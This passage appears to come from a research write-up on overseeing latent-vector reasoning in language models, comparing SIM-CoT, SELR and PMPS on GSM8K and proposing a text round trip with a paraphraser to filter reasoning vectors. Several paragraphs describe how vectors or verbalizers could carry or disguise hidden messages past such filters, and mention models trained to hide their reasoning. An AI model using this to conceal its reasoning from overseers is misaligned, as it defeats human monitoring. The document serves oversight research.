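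All the figures are for grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Tying vectors to written steps raised accuracy in every comparison, so this way of making vectors more translatable need not reduce capability. On GPT-2, two of the models scored slightly higher than written reasoning, though a lead of two points could be due to chance. Written reasoning scored higher on every larger model.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of SELR's deficit to its use of only six latent vectors, while written reasoning uses more than 150 tokens. When they limited written reasoning to six tokens, it scored only 10.3%. The six-token limit allows a fair comparison of efficiency, but an overseer choosing between the two systems would not impose it.

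In Li and colleagues' own comparison, PMPS was at least as accurate as SIM-CoT, scoring 44.4% to SIM-CoT's 42.1% on GPT-2 and 56.6% to 56.0% on Llama-3.2-1B. Since PMPS never turns a vector into text, the accuracy gain seems to come from the extra guidance rather than from readability.

The decoders' translations are only partial evidence of what a vector contains, because training rewards the vector for containing the written step but doesn't penalise it for containing something else. A vector that translates into a sensible sentence can therefore have a second meaning that the translation misses, just as codebook entries can have private meanings.

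SELR's explanations may also be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs them. For a version that answers questions about images, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how well each explanation matched the model's final answer. The average was 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. The low score suggests that on wrong answers the explanation often describes something other than what led to the answer. If it described the reasoning that produced the answer, it should match a wrong answer about as well as a right one. Zhao and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign of faithfulness.

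None of these methods filters the vectors during reasoning. SIM-CoT discards its decoder after training, and SELR generates its explanation after the reasoning is over, so later reasoning steps still receive the original vectors, including any information the text leaves out.

### Which part has to be independent

Of the three models in a text round trip, the paraphraser most needs to be independent of the reasoning model. It only has to read and write ordinary language, so developers can use any model they trust. The reconstructor can be closely related to the reasoning model because it receives only the paraphrased description. It can't recover a message that the text no longer contains, however well it can interpret a private code.

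The verbalizer is the weak point because it determines what the description means. If it turns a hidden message into an innocent-sounding statement, the paraphraser will preserve that statement's meaning. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the reasoning model so that it can interpret that model's vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may still report things the original model would conceal, because training rewards it for describing the vector thoroughly. It is unknown whether this holds for a model trained to hide its reasoning.

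A verbalizer could also do some of the reasoning itself. Given a vector that stands for "the grass grows 2 inches", a capable verbalizer might add that this takes four months. Accuracy after the filter could then be high even if the translation had lost much of what was in the original vector, because the verbalizer had supplied the missing reasoning.

To get an independent verbalizer, developers would need a way to translate vectors from one model's space into another's. Some evidence that this is possible comes from vec2vec, a method Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, which translates text embeddings between models without needing examples of the same text embedded by both. The translated embeddings were often very similar to those the second model would have produced, and they still revealed information about the original texts.

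But vec2vec works on embeddings of finished texts, not on the vectors a model produces while reasoning. It is also designed to preserve everything in the embedding, so it would be a poor filter on its own. Its training penalizes failure to recover the original after a round trip, and the same kind of pressure led CycleGAN to hide information. Such a method would be more useful for translating a vector into a form that an unrelated model could describe in words. Denamganaï's test with a second model family doesn't show that this would work, because the outside reconstructor received only text.

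### A round trip between reasoning steps

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that translates a latent reasoning model's vectors into text and back between steps. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* describes the normal arrangement as "open-loop", meaning that later computation uses the latent vectors without any check on what they contain. The rhyme experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 comes closest to a round trip, but it used an ordinary language model, one hidden state and a description that the researchers had deliberately changed.

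Many of the necessary parts already exist. SIM-CoT has a decoder that turns vectors into written steps. Tu and colleagues use an encoder that turns written reasoning into vectors, though only during training. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) lists another system, LaDiR, with a decoder that can turn latent thoughts back into text. A researcher could train a matching decoder and encoder on a small Coconut or CODI model, put a paraphraser between them, and measure accuracy on GSM8K. They could also plant a message to test how much hidden content survives the translation and paraphrasing.

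The translators would need training on latent vectors, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on hidden states from ordinary text, taken from a middle-to-late layer, while Coconut feeds back the final layer's hidden state. The reconstructor recovers a vector's direction but not its length, which should matter little for Coconut because its final normalization layer largely fixes the length.

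Arithmetic would be relatively easy to translate. A step such as 10×3=30 can be worded in few ways, so the decoded text would already be close to a standard form. Other vectors would be much harder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. Translating a vector into text and back would remove all such information, whether a hidden message or useful reasoning.

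Even in a successful experiment, the new vector can contain nothing from the original beyond what is in the paraphrased sentence, so the reasoning model could read the sentence instead. Rebuilding a vector makes sense only if the model uses vectors better than words, or if processing one vector takes less compute than processing the sentence.

At present, the translation takes far more tokens than latent reasoning could save. Written solutions to GSM8K problems average 25 tokens, while six descriptions of up to 500 tokens each would take up to 3,000, before any paraphrasing. A decoder like SIM-CoT's would need only a few tokens per step, but it would write about as much as a model that reasons in text.
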